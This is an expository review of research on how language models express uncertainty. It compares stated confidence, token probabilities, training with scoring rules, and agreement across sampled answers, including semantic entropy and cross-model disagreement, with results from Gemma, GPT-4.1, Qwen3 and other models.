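Researchers who cannot see a model's token probabilities can still ask the model how sure it is. On this view they should ask even when they can see the probabilities, because the reply can concern the whole answer rather than its wording. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) gives the example of a person who thinks a vaccine is likely to work, and whose confidence is about the vaccine, whatever sentence they use to express it. Similarly, when a model answers "George Washington" and adds "90%", the number can express confidence in the claim, and it need not fall because "Washington" would have been an equally good answer.

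Token probability and stated confidence differ most when a question has many right answers. If a user asks for any prime number below 208, a model that spreads its choice evenly over the 46 correct answers gives "7" a probability of about 0.02, but it can still state 100% confidence in that answer.

Asking a model to state its confidence also has practical advantages. It works on closed models, on systems that look facts up in an outside source, and for users who have never heard of token probabilities. Psychologists usually measure people's confidence in a similar way, by asking them.

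Stated confidence fits decision confidence best, because researchers usually ask a model whether the answer it just gave is correct. Asking a model how many of ten problems it could solve, before it tries any of them, measures something closer to self-efficacy.

### Three early results

Lin and colleagues generated many types of arithmetic problems, measured how often GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, solved each type, and trained it to write that percentage after its answers. If it solved 30% of one type of subtraction problem, the training examples showed "30%" after every answer of that type. The roughly 10,000 examples covered only addition and subtraction. They then tested the model on problems with several right answers and on harder problems involving multiplication and division. The table gives Brier scores, for which lower is better.

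| Source of the confidence score | Several right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage, after training | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| Probability of "True", after training | 0.337 | 0.117 |
| One fixed number for every answer | 0.341 | 0.153 |

The stated percentage did best on problems with many right answers, as the argument about such problems predicts. On multiplication and division, both token-based scores beat it, and the fixed number did slightly better too. The training also taught GPT-3 something slightly different from decision confidence. Every problem of a type had the same target, so an easy problem such as 10 × 10 could have a low target if most problems of its type were hard. A model can meet such targets by learning which types of problem it tends to fail, without judging the particular answer.

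In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested chatbots trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude. On three sets of questions, the models' stated confidence was typically better calibrated than their token probabilities, often with half the ECE. The comparison favors stated confidence to some extent, because this training can make token probabilities too extreme, as Kadavath and colleagues had found.

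*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) compared several ways of asking models for their confidence and reached a less favourable result. It found that models usually state a confidence between 80% and 100%, according to *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025).

### How a model arrives at the number

A model might work out its confidence only when asked, or it might already have evaluated the answer. It might also just convert its token probabilities into a percentage. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested these possibilities in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly on the open-weight model Gemma 3 27B. All of them work at Google DeepMind, which leads the development of Gemma.

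The prompt showed Gemma a trivia question and the answer it had given earlier, followed by a line break. It then asked Gemma to choose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without reasoning first, and ended with "Confidence:". The line break matters because a network like Gemma processes each token using only the text before it. At the line break, Gemma has processed the question and the answer but not the request for a confidence rating, so any evaluation of the answer at that point cannot be a response to the request.

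The researchers intervened on the activations, the lists of numbers that the network computes for each token at each of its 62 layers. In the steering experiment, they found the direction in which activations differed between high-confidence and low-confidence answers, then pushed the activations along it. Pushing at the line break raised or lowered the stated confidence, most strongly at layers 21 to 25, and pushing at the final colon did the same at layers 30 to 35. Pushing at the token after the line break had no effect.

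The patching experiment replaced the activations of the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, so that Gemma no longer had information about what the answer was. Its stated confidence fell to the lowest of the ten phrases. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone brought back part of the confidence, and the recovery was largest at layer 25.

In the reverse experiment, noising, the researchers left the answer intact and replaced only the activations at the line break with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence cases, which partly disrupted the ratings. In a fourth experiment, they moved activations at the line break from one question to another. Activations from a low-confidence case lowered the rating of a high-confidence answer, and the reverse swap raised the rating of a low-confidence one. Swaps between cases with similar confidence had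 less effect, which suggests that the activations carried a level of confidence and not just the content of the answer.

Together these experiments suggest that Gemma evaluates the answer as soon as it is complete, stores the result at the line break, and retrieves it at the colon. But the effects were partial. With a shorter prompt, cutting the connection from the colon back to the line break changed about 21% of the ratings, compared with about 10% for an irrelevant token. With the full prompt, the cut made no difference, perhaps because the information travelled through the hundred or more tokens in between. Kumaran and colleagues found a similar role for the line break in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model, although noising at the line break had little effect in Magistral.

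They also tested whether Gemma's stated confidence is just a summary of the token probabilities. Six measures of the token probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, and the activations at the line break explained a further 38%. This resembles Fleming and Daw's account of how people judge their own choices, in which the evidence for judging a choice is correlated with the evidence for making it but not identical to it.

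The extra 38% is variance in the number that Gemma stated, so it could reflect a bias rather than real knowledge of the answer's quality. Kumaran and colleagues cite evidence that models can rate an answer higher because they chose it. On these questions, Gemma's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the plain average of its token probabilities.

### Crowding at the top of the scale

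A model can evaluate its answer usefully inside the network and still state a confidence that is not useful. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, gave mathematical problems to Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B, and collected ten responses to each problem. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5. The stated confidences clustered at a few high values even when the answer was wrong.

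The smallest models can be worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) found that Gemma 3 4B gave a confidence at the top of the scale for 97.7% of its answers to trivia questions, although it got only 57.2% of them right. Scores this uniform can hardly separate right answers from wrong ones, and the AUROC was 0.554.

Not all models show this crowding. The larger Gemma 3 27B used both ends of the ten-phrase scale reasonably often, though it favoured the high end.

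### Scale, wording and persona

The choice of scale has a moderate effect. Gemma 3 27B had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71 with the ten phrases, 0.16 and 0.73 with whole numbers from 0 to 100, and 0.17 and 0.68 with single digits and a very short prompt. Kumaran and colleagues did not use the same set of questions each time, so some of these differences may be due to the questions rather than the scale.

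Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B separately on different confidence scales. On mathematics, the AUROC was 0.74 with "low", "medium" and "high", 0.79 with digits, and 0.82 with decimal probabilities. A finer scale leaves fewer ties, which may account for part of the improvement. But on general questions, which the training had not covered, the ECE got worse in the same order, from 0.24 to 0.26 to 0.33. A researcher who wants to rank answers and one who wants accurate percentages might therefore choose different scales.

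The wording of the prompt can have a much larger effect. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that are hard for models. When they asked for an answer and a confidence together, the mean confidence was 87% and the accuracy 31%. When they instead showed the model ten questions at a time, asked how many it could answer correctly, and collected the answers separately, the mean confidence was 25% and the accuracy 36%. On an easier set of questions, the same two prompts gave mean confidences of 77% and 75%.

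Both numbers are estimates of how often GPT-4o gets such questions right, and they are 62 points apart, so they can't both be good estimates. This is true even if, as a defender of stated confidence can say, each number is a genuine report on a different subject, because one prompt is about an answer and the other about an ability. Asking beforehand can also be worse. In college-level biology, where Llama-3-70B got 90% of the questions right, its ECE was 0.01 when it stated its confidence with the answer and 0.17 when it estimated beforehand, because the earlier estimates were too low.

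Xu and colleagues then told three models from 2024 to play a role while answering questions and estimating their scores. All three gave higher estimates when playing an expert in the subject and lower ones when playing a layman, although their accuracy stayed about the same. Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Sonnet were also less confident as a woman than as a man, and less confident as someone aged 18 to 24 or over 55 than as someone in between. GPT-4o's confidence differed little between these groups.

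The estimates followed the description of the character, while the answers still drew on everything the models had learned, so anyone who read the estimates as self-assessment would have been misled. One could object that the models were only following the prompt, since a low estimate suits a layman, but a convincing layman would also have given worse answers.

### One draw from many possible numbers

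A stated confidence is text sampled from the model's output probabilities, like the rest of its answer. Suppose that after answering "David Fincher", a model gives a probability of 0.6 to "95%", 0.3 to "80%" and 0.1 to "60%". Most runs will print 95%, some 80% and a few 60%, although the model and its answer are the same. At a temperature near zero, every run prints 95%, but this only hides the variation and doesn't make 95% the right summary. The mean stated confidence is 0.6 × 95 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.1 × 60 = 87%.

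Lin and colleagues used this kind of mean in some of their tests. Calculating it requires the probability the model assigns to each number, so with a closed model the researcher has to ask for its confidence several times and average the replies, which makes the method less convenient.

Averaging does not help when the answer changes from run to run. *Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025) reports an example from Xiong and colleagues in which a model gives one answer with 100% confidence and then, in a second sample, a different answer to the same question with 95%. If only one of the answers can be right, credences in them should add up to no more than 1, so the two statements cannot both report a single, coherent state of belief. They could still be separate evaluations, each made after the model had settled on an answer and each too high. On that reading, stated confidence would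 still measure decision confidence, but not credence.

### Imitation

People write "I'm 95% sure" far more often than "I'm 37% sure", and models learn from what people write. A model could therefore state a high number simply because one usually follows a fluent answer. The persona results fit this explanation well, since they show models adjusting their stated confidence to the kind of speaker the prompt describes.

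Lin and colleagues think it unlikely that the GPT-3 they trained was imitating human doubts. GPT-3 outperformed most people on a quiz about computer security, yet was much worse than people at sums such as 2 × 3 × 7. If it had copied human doubts, its confidence would have been too low on the quiz and too high on the sums. This is a good argument about a model that has learned to state numbers matching its own record, but it hardly applies to a chatbot that lacks this training and states 95% confidence in every answer.

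Imitation and self-evaluation can also operate together. In Gemma 3 27B, the evaluation at the line break affects which phrase the model chooses, but patterns learned from text may still determine how the model puts that evaluation into words. Cacioli cites two findings that suggest this. Miao and Ungar found that the direction in a network's activations that tracks accuracy is at right angles to the one that tracks stated confidence, and Zhao and colleagues identified parts of a network that inflate the confidence stated for wrong answers.

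### Reasoning before the number

Written reasoning pushes an answer's token probabilities close to 1, but Yoon and colleagues found that it tends to improve stated confidence. Podolak and Verma varied how much one model, DeepSeek R1-32B, reasoned on 270 questions. When the model stopped before using up its reasoning allowance, their program added "Wait," and made it continue.

The AUROC of the stated confidence was 0.56 without any reasoning and 0.80 with up to 500 tokens of reasoning. The mean confidence in right answers stayed at about 95%, while the mean for wrong answers fell to about 80%. Accuracy also rose from 41% to 63%, which makes the two AUROC values hard to compare. The comparison is cleaner on questions that only required the model to recall a fact, where about 200 tokens of reasoning barely changed the accuracy (51% to 53%) but raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84.

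Podolak and Verma's explanation is that reasoning makes a model write out competing answers. A model that has written "Cambridge", then "London?", then "Cambridge" again can base its stated confidence on that back-and-forth. They tested this by giving DeepSeek's reasoning to a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to predict DeepSeek's final answer. The spread of GPT-4o-mini's predictions separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well as DeepSeek's stated confidence did (AUROC 0.841 against 0.851).

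Podolak and Verma's results suggest that reasoning helps a model turn the information it contains into a useful number. The results don't establish the paper's stronger conclusion, that DeepSeek has no hidden sense of confidence to consult and must write out the alternatives to find out how uncertain it is. The AUROC of 0.66 without reasoning is weak but better than chance. The two models' scores had a rank correlation of only 0.57, so they often ordered the answers differently. A model can also contain information that it fails to state. Cacioli trained a simple classifier to tell Gemma 3 4B's right answers from its wrong ones using the activations at the end of the answer. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.805, compared with 0.554 for the model's stated confidence. Kumaran and colleagues also found an internal evaluation in Gemma 3 27B when it did no reasoning.

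### Training with a scoring rule

If models state poor numbers by habit, training might give them better habits. The obvious approach is to penalise each stated number with the Brier score. Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states c. It loses (1 − c)² if the answer is right and c² if it is wrong, so its expected loss is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

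The first term on the right does not depend on the stated confidence c, and the second is zero only when c equals p. If the true chance is 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 0.7, 0.25 for stating 0.9 and 0.30 for stating 1. Squaring is essential because, if the penalty were the absolute difference between c and the outcome, it would average 0.42 for stating 0.7 and only 0.30 for stating 1, so training would reward exaggeration.

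A Brier penalty on its own has a loophole, because a model could give an absurd answer, state 0 and lose nothing. Wang and colleagues describe a method called RLCR that closes it by adding a reward for being right:

reward = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that states its true chance p earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average. An answer with a 0.7 chance then earns 0.49 and a deliberate mistake earns nothing, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting its chance honestly.

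Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematical problems using several such methods, then tested it on eight sets of mathematical problems and eight sets of other questions.

| Training | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other questions | AUROC, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
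| RLCR | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Prepared examples, then RLCR | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

RLCR more than halved the ECE on mathematics, yet the numbers stayed crowded. Between an easier set of problems and a harder one, the trained model's accuracy fell by 39.1% and its mean confidence by only 9.7%. Wang and colleagues trace this to the way reinforcement learning works. The model samples responses, and training raises the probability of those that earn more than average. For a particular number i, the push on its score is

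πᵢ × (uᵢ − J)

where πᵢ is the probability that the model states that number, uᵢ is the expected reward for stating it and J is the average reward. If a model states 40% once in a hundred responses, the push towards 40% is only a hundredth of what the difference in reward would otherwise produce. Training can hardly teach a model to use numbers that it almost never tries.

Their remedy is to show the model a wide range of confidence values before reinforcement learning. They sampled 50 responses to each problem and scored each response 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. The target confidence for a response was halfway between its score and the average score for that problem. If 60% of the responses were right, a right one got a target of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.3. They then chose examples so that every target value appeared equally often. This lowered the ECE and raised the AUROC for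 all five reinforcement learning methods they tried, on mathematics and on other questions. Without reinforcement learning, it lowered the AUROC on other questions from 0.66 to 0.61.

Cacioli's attempt shows how such training can fail. He registered his method and success criteria in advance. He sampled ten answers from Gemma 3 4B to each of 2,000 trivia questions, converted the number of right answers into a confidence target between 5% and 95%, and trained the model to state that target. To avoid teaching the model falsehoods, he trained only on the 1,107 questions for which its most common answer was right. The AUROC on new questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points. The filter had removed nearly all the examples with low targets, so the model learned to state high confidence even more often.

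He then repeated the training on all 2,000 questions, a change he had not registered. The AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control with shuffled targets stayed at 0.501. But the model now stated either 5% or 95% confidence for almost every answer. It was right 22.3% of the time when it stated 5% and 77.1% when it stated 95%, so its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well but was far too extreme. Because Cacioli chose this version after seeing the first one fail, the result needs replication.

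### Whether training reveals a confidence or creates one

On one account, training teaches the model to express uncertainty that it already represents. Cacioli applied the classifier to Gemma's activations before training, and it separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the model's statements did after training, so the activations already contained the information. Lin and colleagues found that GPT-3 was almost as well calibrated after seeing 50 examples in its prompt as after training on 10,000. Fifty examples are probably too few to teach a model which of many kinds of arithmetic it gets wrong, but they might be enough to show it how to express the uncertainty it already has.

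The opposing account is that training teaches the model a new skill, predicting whether its answers will match an answer key. A classifier is also trained on the key, so its success shows that a researcher can extract the information, but not whether the model ever used it as confidence. Cacioli describes his targets as derived from the model's own samples, but he set them by counting how many samples were correct. When the model gave the same wrong answer all ten times, its target was 5%, which required information from outside the model that the answer was wrong. The training also changed the model's answers, and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.7%, so the confidence it states after training is not strictly a report on the original model.

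If training teaches a model to read out a confidence it already has, the skill should carry over to new subjects better than if the model learns which topics it tends to fail on. In Wang and colleagues' study, RLCR raised the AUROC by 0.10 on mathematics and by 0.04 on other questions. Cacioli's second version reached 0.774 on trivia but only 0.616 on the general-knowledge test MMLU, up from 0.535. Some of the skill carries over but much of it does not, which suggests that training does both.

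Kumaran and colleagues' methods would allow a more direct test. A researcher could find the direction that separates high from low confidence in the untrained model's activations at the line break, then push the trained model's activations along it. If the trained model's stated confidence changed as the untrained model's did, it would depend at least partly on an evaluation that existed before training.

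## The view that agreement across samples is its confidence

A model that states 100% confidence in an answer may give a different answer on the next run. On this view, the change is better evidence of the model's confidence than the percentage, because a firm belief should produce the same answer each time. Someone who knows that David Fincher directed *Fight Club* will name him every time, while someone who is guessing may say Fincher one day and Quentin Tarantino the next. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this reasoning to language models and treats incompatible answers to the same question as a sign that the model has no stable belief.

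The method needs only the text of the answers, so it works on models whose owners withhold token probabilities. It also doesn't depend on self-report, so a model's habit of writing "95%" cannot distort it. Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, sampled 40 answers to each question in nine sets of reasoning problems and used the share that matched the most common answer as a confidence score. For GPT-4, this gave a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.119, compared with 0.154 for the better of two kinds of stated confidence. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, it gave 0.154, compared with 0.252 for length-normalised token probability.

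### Counting strings and counting meanings

Suppose ten runs produce "David Fincher" four times, "Fincher" three times, "Quentin Tarantino" twice and "Sofia Coppola" once. A program that compares the answers character by character would measure agreement as 0.4. But seven of the ten answers name the same director, so the agreement by meaning is 0.7.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced a measure that counts meanings and also takes account of how the other answers are spread. The researcher samples several answers, groups those that mean the same, and calculates the entropy of the groups:

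semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the probability of meaning c and the sum runs over all the meanings. Entropy is zero when every answer means the same, and it rises as the answers spread over more meanings. For the ten answers about *Fight Club*, it is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

in units called nats. Three equally common directors would give 1.10 nats. If the program treated "David Fincher" and "Fincher" as different answers, the entropy would be 1.28 nats, although the model would be no less sure who directed the film.

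To group the answers, a second language model checks whether two answers imply each other. It reads the question along with each answer, because "Fincher" on its own doesn't imply anything. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 answers by hand and found that this check was right 92.7% of the time on trivia questions and 95.5% on questions about a passage of text.

The rule that two answers share a meaning only if each implies the other can be too strict. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model asked when a television service began sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The date implies the year but not the reverse, so the program counted two meanings and measured lower confidence, though the difference probably didn't matter to the question.

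Kuhn and colleagues calculated p(c) by adding up the probabilities of the sampled answers in each group, which requires access to token probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues added a "discrete" version that uses the share of answers in each group, as in the calculation above, and found that it worked about as well. They tested models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on trivia, science, arithmetic and general questions, with ten samples per question. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping and 0.698 for P(True).

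Two biographies of the same person may differ because one covers her family and the other her career, so longer texts need an extra step. Farquhar and colleagues split biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. A claim looked doubtful if the new answers disagreed with it or with each other. The resulting score separated true claims from false ones better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

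The same ten answers can produce quite different scores. Lyu and colleagues compared agreement with the gap between the shares of the two most common answers and with an entropy score rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For the *Fight Club* answers, agreement is 0.7, the gap is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, and the entropy score is 1 − 0.80 / ln 3 = 0.27. Agreement worked best for most of the open-weight models, while the other two did slightly better for GPT-4. Any of them may be useful for ranking answers, but because they give different numbers, at most one can be the model's credence that Fincher directed the film.

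### What sampling adds to token probability

For one-token answers at a temperature of 1, sampling adds nothing to the token probability. Each run is an independent draw from the same distribution. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.7, then the expected share of "Yes" over n runs is also 0.7, and its standard error is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / n)

which shrinks towards zero as n grows. After a thousand runs, the researcher would have an estimate of 0.7, give or take about 0.014, of a number that the model's final layer gives exactly. A match between the two signals therefore only confirms that the program samples correctly.

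Sampling is more useful when answers are longer. The share of sampled answers that name Fincher, however they word it, directly estimates the total probability of all answers that name him. This largely removes the problem of probability being split among different wordings of the same answer.

Sampling also picks up uncertainty that written reasoning hides, because answers can differ between runs even when the final token looks almost certain in each one. This may partly explain why Lyu and colleagues found that asking for an explanation before the answer improved larger models' Brier scores, whereas Fu and colleagues found that written reasoning usually made the calibration of token probabilities worse. But explanations also tend to make answers more accurate, which can itself improve a Brier score.

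### A disposition to answer

Agreement across samples best fits credence if a credence is a stable disposition to give one answer rather than another. It also fits some psychologists' view that confidence reflects how likely a person is to make the same choice again.

Decision confidence, by contrast, is an estimate of whether one's own answer is correct. The model that says "Fincher" on the fourth run has no access to the other nine answers, and only the researcher has the figure of 0.7. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They take the success of semantic entropy as evidence that models are better at "knowing what they don't know" than earlier work suggested, but add that "they just don't know they know what they don't know". Researchers can train a model to state a number based on its own repeated answers, as Cacioli tried to do, but a model's answers can agree without this ability.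 Similarly, a loaded die can have a stable disposition to land on six in 70% of throws without estimating anything.

### Temperature and sampling rules

Agreement depends on how the program draws its samples as well as on the model. Suppose two one-token answers have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, these become 0.84 and 0.16, and at 2 they become 0.60 and 0.40. A researcher can therefore move the expected agreement from 0.60 to 0.84 without changing the model or the question.

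The sampling rule can have an even larger effect, because many programs discard unlikely tokens before drawing one. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than p. Suppose "David", "Quentin" and "Sofia" have probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If p is 0.9, the program discards "Sofia" and the probability of "David" rises to 0.88. If p is 0.8, the program keeps only "David", so every run begins with that name and the model looks certain.

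Published studies use different sampling settings. Lyu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.4, which turns probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 for two answers into 0.89 and 0.11. Kuhn and colleagues got their best AUROC at 0.5, which they explain as a compromise, because a higher temperature makes the answers more varied but less accurate. Farquhar and colleagues used a temperature of 1, but with a top-p of 0.9 and a top-k of 50. They report that their method isn't particularly sensitive to such details. That is more reassuring for someone who wants to rank answers than for someone who wants to say that the model's credence is 0.7, because a ranking can stay the same when every score changes.

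Keeling and Street regard the training temperature as the least arbitrary choice and suggest combining it with top-p sampling at p = 1, which discards nothing. Answers then occur with the probabilities that the model learned in training. They think this removes the distortion but leaves the main question open, because nobody has explained why the frequency of an answer should match a degree of belief in it.

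The way people answer questions gives some reason to doubt that agreement across samples is a model's confidence. A quiz contestant who is 70% sure that Fincher directed a film, and has no better candidate, will say "Fincher" every time, because that gives her the best chance of being right. She won't say "Tarantino" a fifth of the time to reflect her doubts. A model's answers vary because a program draws tokens at random, and it would do this whether or not the probabilities were degrees of belief. A defender can reply that the random draws are just a way to measure the model's learned probabilities. But the defender would then have to show that those probabilities are credences, and agreement can't show that by itself.

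Researchers can't always choose the setting, either. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) could not control the temperature or switch off internal reasoning when sampling Anthropic's Claude models.

### Small samples

Even with a well-chosen setting, a small number of runs gives a coarse score. If a model would give an answer 70% of the time in the long run, the standard error with 20 samples is about 10 percentage points, so an observed share of 60% or 80% would not be unusual. Unanimous answers can also mislead, because a model that gives an answer 90% of the time will give it ten times in a row in about 35% of ten-sample tests.

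Agreement is also biased upward, because researchers usually score whichever answer was most common. A model that is evenly split between two answers usually won't produce exactly five of each in ten runs. Over many such tests, its agreement will average about 0.62, and with 50 runs per test, about 0.56.

Lyu and colleagues found notable improvements in calibration with as few as three to five samples, and Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 were often enough. These findings describe average performance over many questions, where errors in individual scores partly cancel out, which doesn't help a user decide whether to trust one particular answer.

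Extra samples also take time and money, but some questions need fewer than others. Ding simulated a rule that stopped sampling once the answers reached a consensus. The rule used about 20 samples per question on average instead of 50, and the majority answers were wrong just as often.

### Questions with several right answers

A model's answers can also vary because the question has more than one good answer. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a researcher who asks a model 20 times for an over-the-counter drug that treats headaches. The model names ibuprofen 12 times, acetaminophen six times and something wrong twice. Eighteen of the 20 answers are right, but agreement is only 0.6 for ibuprofen and 0.3 for acetaminophen.

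To measure this effect, Wang, Ni and colleagues wrote 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six right answers. Many asked for one person who had won a certain award between two dates, so the researchers could add right answers by widening the range of dates. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-70B, in per cent.

| Right answers per question | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
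| Sample agreement | 51.3 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 35.9 |
| Confidence score based on semantic entropy | 60.8 | 57.9 | 49.7 | 45.2 |
| Stated confidence | 94.8 | 94.7 | 93.1 | 92.3 |

As the number of right answers to a question grew, the model was right more often but its samples agreed less. Semantic entropy didn't help, because right answers such as ibuprofen and acetaminophen differ in meaning. Stated confidence hardly changed, but it was far too high throughout.

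Agreement fell by about 15 percentage points in the 70-billion-parameter model and by less than 6 in the 8-billion-parameter one. Wang, Ni and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model's greater knowledge, which gave it a wider set of plausible answers and so more ways for its samples to disagree. If they are right, agreement can make a better-informed model look less confident than a poorly informed one.

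They propose adding up the probabilities of all the sampled responses, assuming that a model gives high probabilities to answers it knows and low ones to guesses. On a mixture of all four kinds of question, this method had an AUROC of 0.767, compared with 0.753 for agreement and 0.725 for semantic entropy. The improvement is small, and the method requires token probabilities, so it loses one of the main advantages of sampling. The total is also hard to interpret as a credence. If the researcher counts each distinct response once, the total is the share of the model's probability that the samples covered, which would approach 1 for any question with enough samples.

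A simpler solution is to ask about one proposition at a time. Keeling and Street describe a version in which the researcher repeatedly asks "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and counts how often the model answers "Yes". A model that splits its answers between two headache drugs could still say "Yes" every time to "Does ibuprofen treat headaches?" This brings the measurement closer to a credence. But the researcher has to supply the answer, and a model that tends to agree with suggestions may say "Yes" to a wrong one.

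### Mistakes that every sample repeats

Agreement across samples cannot reveal an error that a model makes every time. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that another run might produce a different answer. Their example is a model that sometimes names the right target of a cancer drug and sometimes a similar but wrong one. A model that has learned a common misconception from its training data can repeat it in every sample, and its semantic entropy will then be zero.

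Ding's audit suggests that such errors are common on hard questions. Ding notes that researchers first used repeated sampling to improve accuracy by taking a majority vote, and only later treated the size of the majority as a confidence score. To test this score, Ding analysed 265,000 answers that 53 students on a graduate computer science course collected from three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The students sampled 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1.

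Higher agreement was only loosely associated with more accurate majority answers, with a rank correlation between 0.20 and 0.59 depending on the model, the prompt and the test. GPT-4.1 gave the least useful scores. The table compares it with the smaller GPT-4.1 mini on the science questions.

| Model | Mean agreement | Majority answer right | Cases with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among those cases |
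|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 52% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 77% | 48% |

The larger model's answers agreed more across samples but were no more accurate, and nearly half of its high-agreement answers were wrong. For 28% of the science questions, every student who asked GPT-4.1 got a confident wrong answer, though on average only two or three students tried each question. Ding suggests that training after the initial text-prediction stage may concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right. Lyu and colleagues found a similar pattern in OLMo 7B, an open-weight model. The Brier score of its agreement worsened from 0.20 to 0.24 after training to follow instructions, and to 0.27 after reinforcement learning from human feedback.

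The audit is limited because the students wrote their own prompts and didn't record which release of each model they used, and because some GPQA questions may have wrong answer keys. Ding repeated the comparison on 48 science questions, using known model releases, and again found higher agreement in the larger model at equal accuracy. The OpenAI models date from 2025 and are not reasoning models, so the 48% error rate may not apply to current systems. Asking GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step reduced the error rate among its high-agreement answers from 39% to 28%.

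Some of the agreement depended on the order of the options rather than their content. When Ding shuffled the four options, GPT-4.1 mini kept the same majority answer across orders in only 35% of 48 cases, and GPT-4.1 in 56%. Both models chose option D too rarely, whatever answer it contained. This undermines the argument for agreement more directly than the wrong answers do. If a firm belief should produce the same answer each time, it should also do so when the options are reordered. Fifty runs of an identical prompt can't test that, so a better protocol would vary the order and the wording as well as the random draws.

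A model can give the same wrong answer in every sample. This is less of a problem when agreement is used to measure confidence than when it is used to judge correctness, since a person can also be very sure of a misconception. *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, a short MIT News article, describes agreement across repeated prompts as a measure of "self-confidence" and warns that even an impressive model can be confidently wrong.

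### Disagreement between models

In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) distinguish how confident a model is from how confident its users should be in it. To estimate the second, they compare the model's answers with those of similar-sized models from different companies. If the model is wrong in a way peculiar to its own training, the others will probably answer differently.

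The calculation uses a similarity score that is close to 1 when two answers mean the same and close to 0 when they don't. A model's disagreement with itself is 1 minus the average similarity between its own answers. Its disagreement with other models is 1 minus the average similarity between its answers and theirs. Suppose one model wrongly names Tarantino in every run and four others always name Fincher. The first model's disagreement with itself is 0, so it looks certain, but its disagreement with the others is 1. If two of the four also named Tarantino, its disagreement with the others would be 0.5.

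Hamidieh and colleagues tested the method on five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. To keep the number of answers equal, they compared ten answers from one model with two from each of the five. Averaged over the models, the new score had a higher AUROC than self-agreement on all ten tasks. On SimpleQA, it raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o, and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gain was largest on tasks where correct answers tend to look alike and wrong ones vary. It was smaller on tasks with many acceptable answers, because two models can disagree when both are right.

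The method also fails when models share their mistakes, and Ding found signs that they do. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong option on ten (67%) of the 15 science questions they both got wrong. The expected figure, given how often each model chose each letter, was 31%. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was similar. For Claude Opus 4.7, the overlap was six out of 12, which could be due to chance. The samples are small, and faulty questions may explain some of the shared errors.

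The two studies are compatible. An open question about a name or a date has many possible wrong answers, so models that get it wrong will often give different answers. A multiple-choice question offers only three wrong options, and every model may choose the same one. Disagreement between models is therefore a useful sign that an answer may be wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence that it is right.

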